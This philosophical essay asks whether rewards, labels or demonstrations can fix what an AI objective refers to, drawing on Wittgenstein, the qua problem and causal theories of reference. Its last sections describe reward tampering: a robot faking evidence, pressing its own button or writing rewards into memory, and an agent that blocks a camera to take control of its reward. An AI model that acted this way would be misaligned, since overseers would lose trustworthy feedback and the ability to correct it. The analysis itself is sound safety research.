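# Can pointing fix what a reward or objective refers to?

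## Specifying an objective by pointing

A pointing specification is an objective that a person conveys to an AI system by indicating instances of what they want instead of describing it. The person might reward the system after it does something well, label a set of examples, or carry out a task while the system observes. Philosophers use the term "ostension" for the general practice of conveying what one means by indicating an instance of it, as an adult does by holding up a red cup and saying "red" to a child.

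Suppose an adult holds up a red cup to teach a child the word "red". The cup is also round, made of china and in the adult's hand, and the gesture looks the same whichever of these the adult means. Wittgenstein discussed this difficulty in his remarks on ostensive definition. *Individual vs. Joint Perception* (2021), a study of the pointing gesture, calls pointing "overloaded" because one gesture has many interpretations, and people use context to choose among them. A machine that receives a reward or an example has the same problem, usually with less context. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the act, its causal history or the surrounding world settles what the person meant, or whether the person must also put it into words.

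### Reward, objective and training

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. After it acts, it receives a number called the reward, which is assigned by a rule called the reward function. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. It can turn the heater on or off, and it receives a reward of 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and training is the repeated adjustment of that policy. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the thermostat learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, because doing so has brought more reward.

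The objective is the quantity that training pushes up (or, in methods that count errors, pushes down). For reinforcement learning the usual form is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where π is the policy, s and a are the situation and the action at step t, r is the reward function, and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula contains only numbers. The thermostat's reward has something to do with a warm room because a programmer tied r to the temperature.

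*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that "goal" in this field sometimes means maximising total reward and sometimes means a concrete accomplishment, such as grasping a spoon. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis connects the two by holding that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it outright. Even when it holds, it guarantees only that some reward function expresses a given purpose. It does not determine which purpose a person had in sending a particular reward.

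### Why designers point

Some objectives are easy to write down. In chess, Van Roy (2025) explains in *Reward Learning*, a designer can assign 1 to every winning position, −1 to every losing one and 0 to the rest, since the player cares about the queen only as a means to winning. Household preferences are harder to specify. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot that arrives in a new home and has to learn where its owners like things stowed and which tools they use for what. They write that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem itself. Lambert gives the same reason for the rise of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the first ChatGPT. In this method, people compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences,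 and the system is then trained to raise the score that this model assigns. People can often tell which of two answers they prefer without being able to state a rule that would produce the better one.

Pointing and describing are easy to tell apart in simple cases. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) gives the example of a pupil who writes 18 + 17 = 25. The teacher can mark the answer wrong, show the right answer, 35, or explain that the pupil forgot to carry the ten. Given only the mark or the right answer, the pupil still has to work out the mistake that the explanation states directly. For robots, Metz and colleagues similarly distinguish feedback on an instance (a score for this action) from feedback on a feature (a remark that wooden surfaces need a special cleaner).

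### Rewards, labels and demonstrations

The simplest way to specify an objective by pointing is to send a reward after an event. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, is based on the assumption that the human trainer has an internal reward function. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes this function as mapping each action the trainer observes to a negative, neutral or positive response.

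People seem to use rewards to point something out, not just as payment. In two experiments, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* had people train a virtual animal to test whether teachers expect a learner to collect as much reward as possible or to treat each reward as a comment on what it has just done. The results of both experiments favoured the second account. A standard reinforcement learner, however, treats reward only as a number to maximise.

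With labelled examples, a person sorts many cases at once. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, imagines one person placing objects on a pedestal in front of an AI system's webcam while another presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. The system has to find a rule that separates scenes with a press from those without one, and later produce scenes like those with a press itself. The negative cases provide contrast, which a single reward lacks. For example, a red ball with no press is evidence that redness was not enough.

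In a demonstration, a person points to their own behaviour. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as an example of optimal behaviour for the agent to imitate, and generally assumes that it is optimal under the demonstrator's internal reward function. To do more than imitate the behaviour, a learner has to infer that function from it, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

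Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, bring rewards, demonstrations and comparisons under one formula. They treat each act of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C, and they use a "grounding function" ψ to translate each option into a trajectory, that is, a course of behaviour by the robot. The person chooses approximately well by the reward function r that they have in mind:

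$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

A larger β represents a more reliable person. The robot starts with a prior belief about which reward functions are likely and shifts it toward those that make the observed choice probable. For a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the person could have shown. For a reward, ψ turns the choice into a comparison: the robot's behaviour was at least as good as what the person expected. The designer has to supply C, ψ and the prior, so some interpretation takes place before any feedback arrives. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that inferences about the reward may be worse if the designer guesses the hidden set of options wrongly.

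### A cup in the sink

A household robot picks up a dirty cup from the table and puts it in the sink. An operator watching presses a reward button, and the robot receives +1. Suppose the operator wants dirty dishes to end up in the sink. That outcome is the intended referent of the press, the feature of the world that the person giving the reward wants the system to pursue.

Many other things were present at the same moment, and each is a candidate referent, something the press could be taken to indicate. The candidates include this particular cup, cups in general (clean or dirty), the empty table that the same movement produced, the careful grip of the robot's hand, the operator's approval, and the signal from the button.

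The sink might also matter only as a step toward a clean cup. Van Roy describes a similar confusion of means with ends in an experiment by Christiano and colleagues. People chose between short clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The policy trained on these choices stalled at the top of the ladder. According to Van Roy, people's choices reflect the rewards they anticipate, but the learning method assigned the value of what lay beyond the ladder to the ladder itself.

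The operator may instead have given the reward because the robot did better than yesterday. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that whether trainers respond positively or negatively to a decision depends on how the learner currently behaves. If a robot used to drop cups, an operator might reward it for getting one as far as the counter, but withhold the reward for the same act a month later.

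### Reference, discovery and pursuit

Discussions of such cases often conflate three questions. The question of reference is what makes one candidate, and not another, the thing that the press indicates. The question of discovery is how a learner could find out which candidate it is. The question of pursuit is what the system ends up aiming at after training.

A label can refer to one thing while a classifier learns to respond to another. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, recalls an image classifier that came to equate snowy landscapes with photographs of wolves, because every wolf in its training images stood in snow. The label "wolf" clearly referred to the animal, since the people who applied it were using an ordinary word. But the classifier could not learn from the images that the animal mattered and the snow did not. A reward button has no ordinary meaning,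 so in the cup case it is also an open question what the reward refers to.

Research on reward learning is mostly about discovering the reward. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot starts with a diagnosis of which features its training left underspecified. It then asks the person to compare behaviours that differ in those features, with a short explanation that directs attention to them. In simulation and in a user study, the robot recovered the true reward faster than a standard method of choosing questions. However, an error in the diagnosis carries over into the questions. The experiment also relies on an assumption about reference, namely that there is a true reward to recover.

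What a system pursues depends on what training does to it. The post *Reward button alignment* considers a future AI system with a brain-like design whose reward function is a physical button on a wall, and predicts that the system will generally want people to press the button, much as an addict wants a drug. One reply doubts this because human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, so a clever system might not end up pursuing button presses. Neither outcome would change what the operator meant. Byrnes notes in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* that a system receives reward only during training, not in ordinary use. After training, a robot acts on whatever dispositions the button presses produced, with no further presses to correct it.

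### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Evidence underdetermines an answer when it fits several, although one of them may be correct. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. The person's reward function has three weights, one for keeping off the rug, one for not getting it dirty and one for reaching a goal. The person prefers a route around the rug to one across it. That choice rules out the half of the possible reward functions on which crossing the rug is good. It doesn't show how much the person values the goal, because both routes end there. The person does value the goal to some definite degree, and a comparison with a route that stops short of it would help to reveal how much.

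Indeterminacy means that no fact makes one answer correct and the others wrong. Metz and colleagues note that a true reward function might not exist where people judge by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences, such as those about aesthetics. For example, an owner might prefer cushion arrangement A to B, B to C, and C to A. No assignment of numbers to the three arrangements reproduces those preferences, so there is no reward function for the owner's presses to express, and asking more questions would only make the inconsistency clearer.

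Underdetermination and indeterminacy are easy to confuse because both leave a learner with several possible meanings. If the cup press is underdetermined, the operator meant something definite, and better evidence may reveal it. If it is indeterminate, there is no definite meaning for evidence to reveal until somebody adds a fact that settles it.

### The disputed claim

Some hold that a description has to supply that fact. More exactly, they claim that no specification by pointing selects the intended aspect of what it indicates unless someone also describes an intention. "Selects" here means fixing what the pointing refers to. On this view, a learner might still guess right, and training might happen to produce a robot that puts dirty dishes in the sink, but the presses alone did not make dirty dishes the thing they referred to.

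*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) argues for a related but broader claim, that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment (the agreement of an AI system's objectives with human values). Someone could accept this because language makes values easier to discover, and still hold that an unexplained press refers to something definite.

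The disputed claim is universal, so one counterexample would refute it. In that case, something other than a description would give a pointing act a single correct referent. It might be the causal chain from the cup to the press, a real similarity among dirty dishes that the rival groupings lack, or an intention the operator never put into words. Whether the intention qualifies depends on what "describes" means. If a silent thought with the content "dirty dishes belong in the sink" counts as a description, the claim is much easier to defend, but it no longer implies that anyone must tell the robot anything. The designer's choice of options and grounding function raises the same issue, because it narrows the candidates without any words from the operator.

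Supporting the claim would require cases where these alternatives fail, meaning that the referent varies with the description even though the causal history, the surroundings and the similarities among the objects are all the same. Experiments can help, but only indirectly. If two systems receive identical rewards with different stated intentions (words that say which aspect of the reward or example matters) and then behave differently, this shows that the words affected what the systems pursue, but not that the rewards had no referent without them. If a system learned the intended aspect from presses alone, and kept pursuing it in new situations where the candidate aspects no longer coincide, this would show that stated intentions are unnecessary for pursuit in that case. A defender of the claim could still reply that the designer's assumptions served as the description.

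## The qua problem: one pointing act, many candidate referents

*Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953) begins with Augustine's recollection of learning to speak by watching his elders. They named an object and moved towards it, and Augustine gathered from their gestures, faces and tone of voice which thing they meant. In sections 28 to 36, Wittgenstein objects that such a gesture can teach a word only to someone who already knows a lot.

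Wittgenstein gives the example of a speaker who defines the word "two" by pointing at two nuts. The definition is perfectly exact, but the hearer may take "two" as a name for this group of nuts. If the speaker had wanted to name the group, the hearer might have taken the name for a number. A hearer might also take a person's name for the word for a colour, or even for a point of the compass. The speaker can prevent the confusion by saying "this number", which tells the hearer what sort of word to expect. But then the hearer has to know the word "number", which somebody must also have explained.

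Wittgenstein's remark about sepia makes a similar point. A hearer who knows that the speaker is explaining a colour word can learn "sepia" from a single brown sample. Without that knowledge, the hearer could take the word to refer to almost any feature of the object. He concludes that people must already know something, or be able to do something, before they can ask for a thing's name.

Someone might reply that the hearer only has to guess whether the speaker is pointing to the colour, the shape or the number. Wittgenstein then asks what makes pointing to one of these different from pointing to another. A person admiring the blue of a vase might cover its outline with a hand, or screw up their eyes, or do nothing in particular. No single action always goes with attending to the colour, so people are tempted to suppose a mental act makes the difference.

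In the nuts example, the hearer has the difficulty of working out what the speaker meant. The vase example raises the question of what makes it true that the speaker pointed to the blue rather than the shape. That question of reference arises even when nobody is listening. Suppose Adam, alone in a forest, meets a large grey animal and says "I dub this an 'elephant'". Something has to make his new word refer to elephants rather than to mammals or grey things.

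### Reference without descriptions

According to an older theory of reference, associated with Frege and Russell, a word refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it. So if Adam is thinking of a species of animal with a trunk, his word applies to that species.

In the 1970s Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Keith Donnellan argued that speakers often refer to things they describe wrongly or can't describe. One of Kripke's examples is a person whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb. To be wrong about Einstein, this person must be referring to him. The same is true of kinds. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, quotes the philosopher Richard Miller on the naturalists of medieval Europe, who referred to magnets despite being badly mistaken about what magnets are. Kripke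 went further and imagined that cats turn out to be demons planted by a magician. He was inclined to say that this would show that cats are not animals, rather than that there had never been any cats.

In Kripke's alternative, reference begins with a dubbing, in which somebody attaches a new word to a thing or kind that is present. Other speakers then borrow the word, and each use goes back through a chain of speakers to the dubbing. A student today can refer to Kripke because his parents named him Saul and other people passed the name on, whatever the student believes about him. Papic notes in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy* that Kripke still requires one intention, which is that a borrower must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person who supplied it.

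A purely causal theory goes further than Kripke's sketch and holds that causal contact alone can attach a word to its referent. It allows speakers to refer to things they are ignorant or mistaken about, and it appeals to philosophers who want to explain meaning in physical terms. If the link between "elephant" and elephants consists of light, nerves and sound waves, philosophers can explain it without presupposing a mind that already represents elephants.

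### Individuals, parts and kinds

The obstacle is the qua problem, which Kim Sterelny named in a 1983 paper on natural kind terms. "Qua" is Latin for "as", and the problem is to explain what makes Adam's word refer to the animal as an elephant rather than as a mammal. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, finds the problem at three points in Sterelny's paper.

When someone introduces a word for something in front of them, their contact with it doesn't seem to settle whether the word names that individual or a property it has. Someone who looks at a newborn kitten and says a new word might be naming that kitten or introducing a word for all cats.

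If the word names an individual, there are several candidates in the kitten's basket, including the whole cat, the cat without its hair, and the cat during that one second. Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, gives the example of Nana, a cat who appears in the literature on Michael Devitt's version of the causal theory. A person might name Nana while seeing only the part of her that peers round a corner, yet the name refers to all of her. Likewise, people named the whole Moon when they had seen only one side of it.

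If the word names a property, there are again too many candidates. The kitten is a cat, a feline, a mammal and a vertebrate, and it is also soft, orange and somebody's pet.

Nobody seriously thinks that "Nana" names a stretch of fur. But Devitt and Sterelny, who made the qua problem widely known in their textbook *Language and Reality*, think it still needs an answer because people can name any of the candidates if they want to. There are words for species, orders of mammals, colours and parts of the body, so some fact must explain why a dubbing produces one sort of word and not another.

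### The argument against purely causal theories

The case against purely causal theories has four premises.

1. On a purely causal theory, a dubbing attaches a word to its referent through the speaker's causal contact with that referent and through nothing else.
2. In any dubbing, the speaker has causal contact with many candidate referents at once.
3. This contact does not favour one candidate over the others. Light reflected from the elephant is also light reflected from a mammal and from a grey thing.
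4. The word nevertheless refers to one candidate and not to the rest.

It follows that something besides causal contact helps determine what the word refers to. The premise that there are many candidates is hard to deny. A philosopher could reject the premise that the word has a single referent and accept that "elephant" is indeterminate between elephants and mammals. Few do so for ordinary words, but this position is easier to hold for a reward button, because its presses have no established use that would contradict it. Most defenders of purely causal theories dispute the premise that contact favours no candidate. They argue that causation is more selective than it looks.

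The conclusion also leaves open what the additional factor is, so it falls short of showing that every pointing act needs a description.

Miller's version of the problem was that a speaker meets one kangaroo, but the word "kangaroo" covers all of them, including those nobody will ever see. Papic treats this as a separate assumption. Even if Adam had met every living elephant, each one would also have been a mammal, so the question of which kind he had named would remain.

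### A description in the dubber's mind

Devitt and Sterelny responded with a hybrid theory. The dubber must think of the cause of the experience under some general heading, such as "animal" or "material object", though perhaps unconsciously. The heading only has to narrow the candidates. For example, an intention to name a species of animal excludes the kitten's softness and colour, and the causal contact determines which species is named. This requirement applies only to the dubbing, so people who borrow the word later still need no correct description, and those who thought whales were fish still referred to whales.

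The theory also explains why some attempts at naming fail. If the heading is false of the thing in front of the speaker, the word refers to nothing. In an example from the philosopher Amie Thomasson, ornithologists coin "Key sparrow" for what they take to be birds in Florida, then learn that the "birds" were robots planted by a birdwatcher. Thomasson concludes that there are no Key sparrows. Reinikainen thinks the ornithologists accidentally named a kind of robot, since a person can fail at one act and unintentionally succeed at another. The case resembles Kripke's demon cats, and competent philosophers disagree about it, so intuitions about such cases are weak evidence for either side.

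The hybrid theory makes ignorance and error a problem again. If people named cats under the heading "animal species" and the things they named are really demons, then there are no cats. Papic repeats a less fanciful worry from the history of science, which Devitt and Sterelny themselves raise about the word "light". Whoever first used the word probably had ideas that match nothing in modern physics, yet people today seem to be talking about the same thing.

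A vaguer heading is less likely to be false, but it excludes fewer candidates. "Thing" rules out nothing, though it would be true whatever we discovered about cats. "Animal species" rules out whiskers, colours and the class of mammals, but it is wrong if the creature is a demon. A hybrid theorist therefore needs a heading that is specific enough to pick out one referent and general enough to be true, and that someone ignorant of biology could have in mind.

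The hybrid theory also faces a regress, because if "cat" needs the heading "animal", the word or thought "animal" must have acquired its own referent, presumably with the help of a still more general heading. Devitt and Sterelny accept that the chain has to end in basic terms that need no description, but they do not show how those terms escape the qua problem. Children also learn "dog" before "animal" and "car" before "vehicle", whereas the theory seems to require the general category first. Reinikainen offers this as suggestive evidence only, because nobody knows whether the first speakers of a language resembled children learning an existing one. A child could also have the thought of an animal before learning the word.

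### The beaker and the elephant

Deutsch (2021), in *Is There a “Qua Problem” for a Purely Causal Account of Reference*, calls the problem an illusion. He accepts that descriptions fix the reference of some words, but thinks speakers' ignorance and error show that causation alone fixes the reference of many others.

Deutsch's argument starts from Miller's example of hot acid poured into a glass beaker. The beaker breaks because the liquid is hot, not because it is acidic. Causes produce their effects through some of their properties and not others, and nobody thinks this depends on a description in anyone's mind. Deutsch treats Adam's dubbing the same way. The animal was an elephant, a mammal and a loud thing, but it caused Adam to speak as he did because it was an elephant, so his word refers to elephants.

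If this is right, causal contact does favour one candidate. The argument then depends on how to tell which properties of a cause are causally relevant to its effect. Deutsch doesn't define this, so Papic takes a definition from the sources he cites. Let c be the cause, e the effect, F a property of c, and G a property of e.

- F is causally relevant if c, which is F, causes e, which is G, and e would not have been G had c not been F.
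- F is causally irrelevant if c, which is F, causes e, which is G, and e would still have been G had c not been F.

The beaker example passes the test easily, because the glass would have stayed whole if the liquid had been cold, but would still have broken if the liquid had been hot but not acidic. For Adam, Deutsch needs it to be true that he would not have said "I dub this an 'elephant'" if the animal had not been an elephant, but would still have said it if the animal had been silent.

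The test gives wrong answers when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If two snipers hit one target at the same moment, neither shot makes a difference, although both are lethal. Papic sets these cases aside as rare.

### Too many relevant properties

Papic grants for the sake of argument that Adam's words depended on the animal being an elephant, but objects that they also depended on many other things. The same is true of the beaker, which would not have broken if the glass had been thicker or the vessel a different shape. This is not a problem in physics, because an effect can have any number of relevant factors. A basketball bounces because of both its shape and its density, and there is no further question about which is the "real" cause. But a word must have one referent. If relevance determines what "elephant" refers to, then every property that passes the test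 is an equally good candidate for the referent.

Some properties that pass the test are links between the animal and the utterance, such as Adam's perceiving the animal. A defender might exclude these by restricting the test to properties of the animal itself. Papic replies that this assumes the dubbing has already picked out the animal, which is part of what a purely causal theory has to explain. The restriction would also fail to exclude the elephant's location and size, even though "elephant" does not mean "large thing near Adam". Both are relevant because Adam would not have named the elephant if it had been on the other side of the world or too small to see.

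The counterfactual test is also poor at separating elephants from mammals, the contrast that gave the problem its name. An animal that was not a mammal would not have been an elephant either, so if Adam's words depended on its being an elephant, they usually also depended on its being a mammal. The test is good at ruling out properties that merely accompany the right one, as acidity accompanies heat, but much worse at ruling out broader properties that the right one entails.

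Papic concludes that the distinction between the cause of an event and its background conditions cannot supply an objective fact about reference, because which factor people call the cause depends on their interests. People say that a candle caused a house fire and don't mention the oxygen in the room, but an engineer investigating a fire in a chamber that was supposed to contain no oxygen would blame the oxygen. Papic also concludes that many events have several causes even after the background conditions are set aside.

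Papic's other objection concerns Adam's intentions. Suppose he had decided that morning to use the word "elephant" for whatever kind of animal he saw next. If he had then seen a mouse, he would have said the same words, so being an elephant fails the test. Whether a property passes therefore depends on Adam's state of mind. His intention to dub something also passes, since without it he would have said nothing. Papic asks why, if intentions are already among the relevant causes, we shouldn't adopt a hybrid theory in which their content fixes the reference.

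That last step is open to challenge. A dubbing requires an intention to dub something, but that intention doesn't specify whether the word is for elephants or mammals, so its relevance does not show that it selects the referent. Deutsch can accept that Adam wanted to name something and still deny that the content of this wish fixes the referent. According to Reinikainen, Deutsch holds that Adam's word would refer to robots if the creature were a robot, even though Adam meant to name a species. The objection that too many properties pass the test for relevance is harder to answer. A defender could reject the counterfactual definition of relevance, which Papic attributes to Deutsch by inference, but any replacement would have to pick out exactly one property. Papic considers a definition on which a property is relevant if it is essential to the cause, and finds that causes have too many essential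 properties for this to help.

### The test applied to the cup

The operator's button press when the household robot put the dirty cup in the sink is something like a dubbing, so the test can apply to it. Suppose the operator wants dirty dishes in the sink so that somebody will wash them, doesn't mind how the robot carries them as long as nothing breaks, and rewards only what they see. For each candidate referent, the table gives a situation in which it is absent.

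| Candidate | What happens instead | Would the operator still press? |
|---|---|---|
| This particular cup | A different dirty cup goes into the sink | Yes: removed |
| Being a cup | A dirty plate goes into the sink | Yes: removed |
| The careful grip | The robot carries the cup clumsily but safely | Yes: removed |
| The empty table | A vase is left standing on the table | Yes: removed |
| The signal from the button | A loose wire means that pressing sends nothing | Yes: removed |
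| Being a dish | A dirty sock goes into the sink | No: survives |
| Being dirty | A clean cup goes into the sink | No: survives |
| Being in the sink | The dirty cup ends up on the counter | No: survives |
| The prospect of a clean cup | Nobody will ever wash what is in the sink | No: survives |
| Being in the operator's view | The robot does it while the operator is out | No: survives |
| The operator's approval | The operator sees it and does not care | No: survives |

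The test correctly removes the individual cup, the grip and the empty table, which were all as close to the press in space and time as the dirt was. It also keeps every part of the intended referent, a dirty dish in the sink. But it keeps visibility, approval and the prospect of a clean cup as well, and it would keep broader properties such as being a solid object. If the press referred to everything in the lower half of the table, it would not refer to dirty dishes in the sink.

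The answers also depend on what replaces the missing candidate. If the particular cup were removed and not replaced, the robot would have had nothing to carry and the operator would not have pressed the button. The button's signal is ruled out only because the effect being tested is the press. If the effect were instead the +1 that reaches the robot, the signal would be as relevant as any other candidate.

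More important for the dispute about descriptions, the answers depend on the operator. Imagine a second operator who wants the table clear and does not care where the cups go. They watch the same movement and press the same button. For this operator, the vase would prevent a press but the counter would not, so the empty table remains a candidate referent and the sink does not. Two presses that look alike can therefore depend on different things because the operators want different things. Papic makes the same point about Adam and the mouse.

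Such a want need not be a description. The second operator might never have put it into words, even silently, and might be surprised to learn that a vase would have stopped them. A purely causal theorist can count this disposition as part of the causal history of the press. A hybrid theorist will say that a want is always a want for something, and that this content is the descriptive element the theory requires. The table is compatible with both readings.

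### Other ways to narrow the candidates

Causal relevance leaves too many candidates, so several philosophers have proposed an additional condition, which some base on the speaker's abilities. In 1983 Sterelny required a dubber to have in mind some of the sample's causal powers, such as catching mice, and to be able to recognise members of the kind fairly reliably. Miller objected that a person who can pick out kangaroos can thereby pick out hopping marsupials and tourist attractions. In his own version, the animal must give the speaker the ability *because* it is a kangaroo, so a marsupial that was not a kangaroo would have given the speaker a different ability.

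Jutronić answers that the speaker faces a kangaroo and a marsupial at the same time, and that Miller's counterfactuals do not determine which ability takes priority. One of them involves a kangaroo that is not a marsupial, and it is hard to say what anyone could learn from such an animal. Recognition may also be the wrong requirement, because someone who has seen only long-haired cats might not recognise a hairless cat as a cat.

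In 1984, Penelope Maddy proposed that perceiving something as gold and perceiving it as yellow involve different assemblies of nerve cells, so the speaker's neural state settles what they have named without any description. Papic points out that a distant cow can set off the assembly for horses, and a horse in the dark may set off nothing, but "horse" applies to the horse and not the cow. To allow for such mistakes, Maddy added that the assembly is a fallible detector of a real kind in nature. Papic objects that a detector already represents what it detects, so Maddy still has to explain what makes a representation refer to one thing, now for nerve cells instead of words.

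Reinikainen's extra condition is that a word refers to the kind that best explains the properties the speaker perceives in the sample. A speaker who names a cat perceives properties such as whiskers and hunting behaviour. Being a cat explains most of these properties and why they occur together. Being a mammal explains fewer of them, and having whiskers does not explain the others. Following Marion Godman and her co-authors, Reinikainen calls being a cat a super-explanatory property, and this is why "cat" refers to cats. To name animals in general, a speaker would have to perceive a variety of species, because only being an animal explains what those species have in common.

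This account handles the step from cats to mammals, which the counterfactual test could not, but it has more trouble with narrower kinds. Being Siamese explains everything about a Siamese cat that being a cat explains, plus its colouring, so the same reasoning seems to favour the breed over the species. Reinikainen leaves open what happens when a set of perceived properties has more than one such explanation. He also concedes that his proposal does not distinguish a cat from a momentary slice of a cat, and he limits it to some words for observable natural kinds. The proposal would not suit the operator. For artefacts, he says, the explanatory properties are things like maker, design and function, which account for the cup's handle and shape but not for the dirt or the sink.

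The proposal Jutronić finds most promising draws on biological function. Devitt and Sterelny had suggested that a speaker names rabbits, and not mammals, when the speaker's perceptual state has the function of representing rabbits. Karen Neander developed a theory of such states in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). In Jutronić's summary, a perceptual state R represents C if and only if the perceptual system has the function of producing R in response to C, in virtue of its being C. A system has this function if natural selection favoured it for responding in this way. R therefore represents what is supposed to cause it, even when something else does, so the theory allows for error.

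Neander's standard case is a frog that snaps at passing insects. On her theory, the state in the frog's visual system represents something small, dark and moving, because the system evolved to respond to that look and movement. It does not represent a fly or frog food, although flies are what the frog needs. The theory thus gives a single answer where causal contact gave several, but it may not be the answer an observer would have expected.

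Neander restricts the theory to simple perceptual states that involve no concepts. She calls extending it to thoughts about tigers or Mick Jagger the ramping-up problem, and she offers only hints of a solution, for example that the mind might form a category by averaging the shapes of many cows. The operator's kitchen is even harder for the theory to cover. Human eyes did not evolve to detect dishes that belong in the sink, and the button has whatever function its designer or user gave it, so appealing to that function would lead back to somebody's intentions.

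By 2002, Devitt had come to doubt that the qua problem was philosophical and wondered whether it belonged to psychology instead. Maddy answered a similar worry by saying that a scientific account of the mechanism is as good as a conceptual one if the question is how determinate reference is possible. For a reward, the mechanism would be in the operator who presses the button. Studying the robot's circuits could show what the robot learned from the press, but the facts about why the operator pressed the button lie outside the robot.

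## The reward signal and what it is meant to indicate

Most of the candidates so far have been properties of a single object, such as being dirty or being a dish, and Papic objected that too many of them are causally relevant. Other candidates are successive events in a causal chain. When the household robot does its job, a dirty cup lands in the sink, the operator comes to believe it is there, the operator presses the button, and the robot's software receives the number +1. Normally all four events happen together, so the reward could indicate any of them.

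The number is the proximal referent, the signal that reaches the learner. The cup in the sink is the distal referent, the state of affairs earlier in the causal chain that the operator wants the signal to indicate. The belief and the press come between them. The four stop corresponding to one another only when something interferes with the chain.

| What happens | Dirty dish in sink | Operator believes it | Button goes down | Robot receives +1 |
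|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot puts a dirty cup in the sink | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot puts a convincing photograph of a dirty cup there | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot leans on the button | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The robot writes +1 into its own memory | No | No | No | Yes |
| A wire comes loose after an honest job | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If a robot had been through all five situations, only the last column would always match its record of rewards. This is true by definition, because the record consists of the numbers the robot received.

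### The frog and its retina

Philosophers of mind face the same problem with perception, which they call the distality problem. On Neander's theory, a state in the frog's visual system represents something small, dark and moving. An insect causes that state by casting a pattern of light on the frog's retina, so the pattern is also a cause, and a nearer one. A theory of representation has to explain why the state is about the thing in front of the frog rather than the pattern.

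Fred Dretske, who explained representation by the information that one event carries about another, based his answer on perceptual constancy in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A person can recognise a coin from many angles, though each angle casts a different image on the eye. The recognition carries the information that a coin is there, but not which image the coin is casting, so it represents the coin. Someone might reply that it represents the presence of one or another of a long list of images. In a 1986 paper on misrepresentation, Dretske answered that an animal capable of learning keeps adding new cues to such a list, so there is no fixed list for the recognition to represent.

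Neander argues that the frog's visual state represents the thing outside, not the pattern on the retina. Her reason is that the visual system responds to the pattern as a means of responding to the thing outside, and not the other way around.

Both answers are plausible for frogs, but they are harder to apply to a reward. An operator could imitate constancy by pressing a button on Monday, speaking on Tuesday and using a phone on Wednesday. Dishes in the sink would then be common to all the rewards, but no single gesture would. However, the robot's software turns each of these inputs into the same number before any learning takes place, so the rewards still share one proximal signal. Varying the channel therefore counts against the button as the referent, but not against the number.

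Neander's comparison gives different results depending on whether the signal's function comes from the operator's purposes or from training. The operator presses the button to report on dishes, and does not have dishes put in the sink to get the button pressed, so by the operator's purposes the signal is about dishes. In training, the dish is a means to the number, because a robot that receives +1 with nothing in the sink has its behaviour strengthened just as much as if the dish were there. Natural selection differs from training here. A frog whose eyes reported insects where there were none would starve, so selection favoured eyes that kept track of insects.

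### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make the best-known argument about this ambiguity in AI in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, using terms borrowed from the philosophers. They consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes, and argue that it can never tell the message from the referent. Michael Cohen explains the argument at length in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

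Cohen's example starts with a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. Cohen assumes the box is never wrong, so that nothing that goes wrong later can be blamed on human judges misreporting how things are going. A camera points at the screen, a character-recognition program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it must learn from experience which actions make the number go up.

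Let b be the number on the box at time t, c the number the camera sees, and r the reward. Two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards:

$$\text{distal: } r_t = b_t \qquad\qquad \text{proximal: } r_t = c_t$$

If nothing has ever blocked the camera, b and c have always been equal, and the two hypotheses fit the record equally well. Cohen says they are equally correct if the agent never interrupts the channel, which is right as a statement about the evidence. But a sheet of paper in front of the camera would have changed the reward, whether or not anyone tried it. So there is a fact about what produces the reward, even though the record isn't enough to determine it.

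The agent can test whether its reward matches the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It writes a different number on the sheet of paper and holds the sheet between the box and the camera. The reward matches the paper. Cohen and Hutter explain in the Startup Daily article *Here’s what’s dangerous about letting advanced AI control its own feedback* that the agent now remembers a reward that differed from the number on the box, so it can no longer believe that past rewards always matched the box. It then maximises the number the camera sees.

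### The test in numbers

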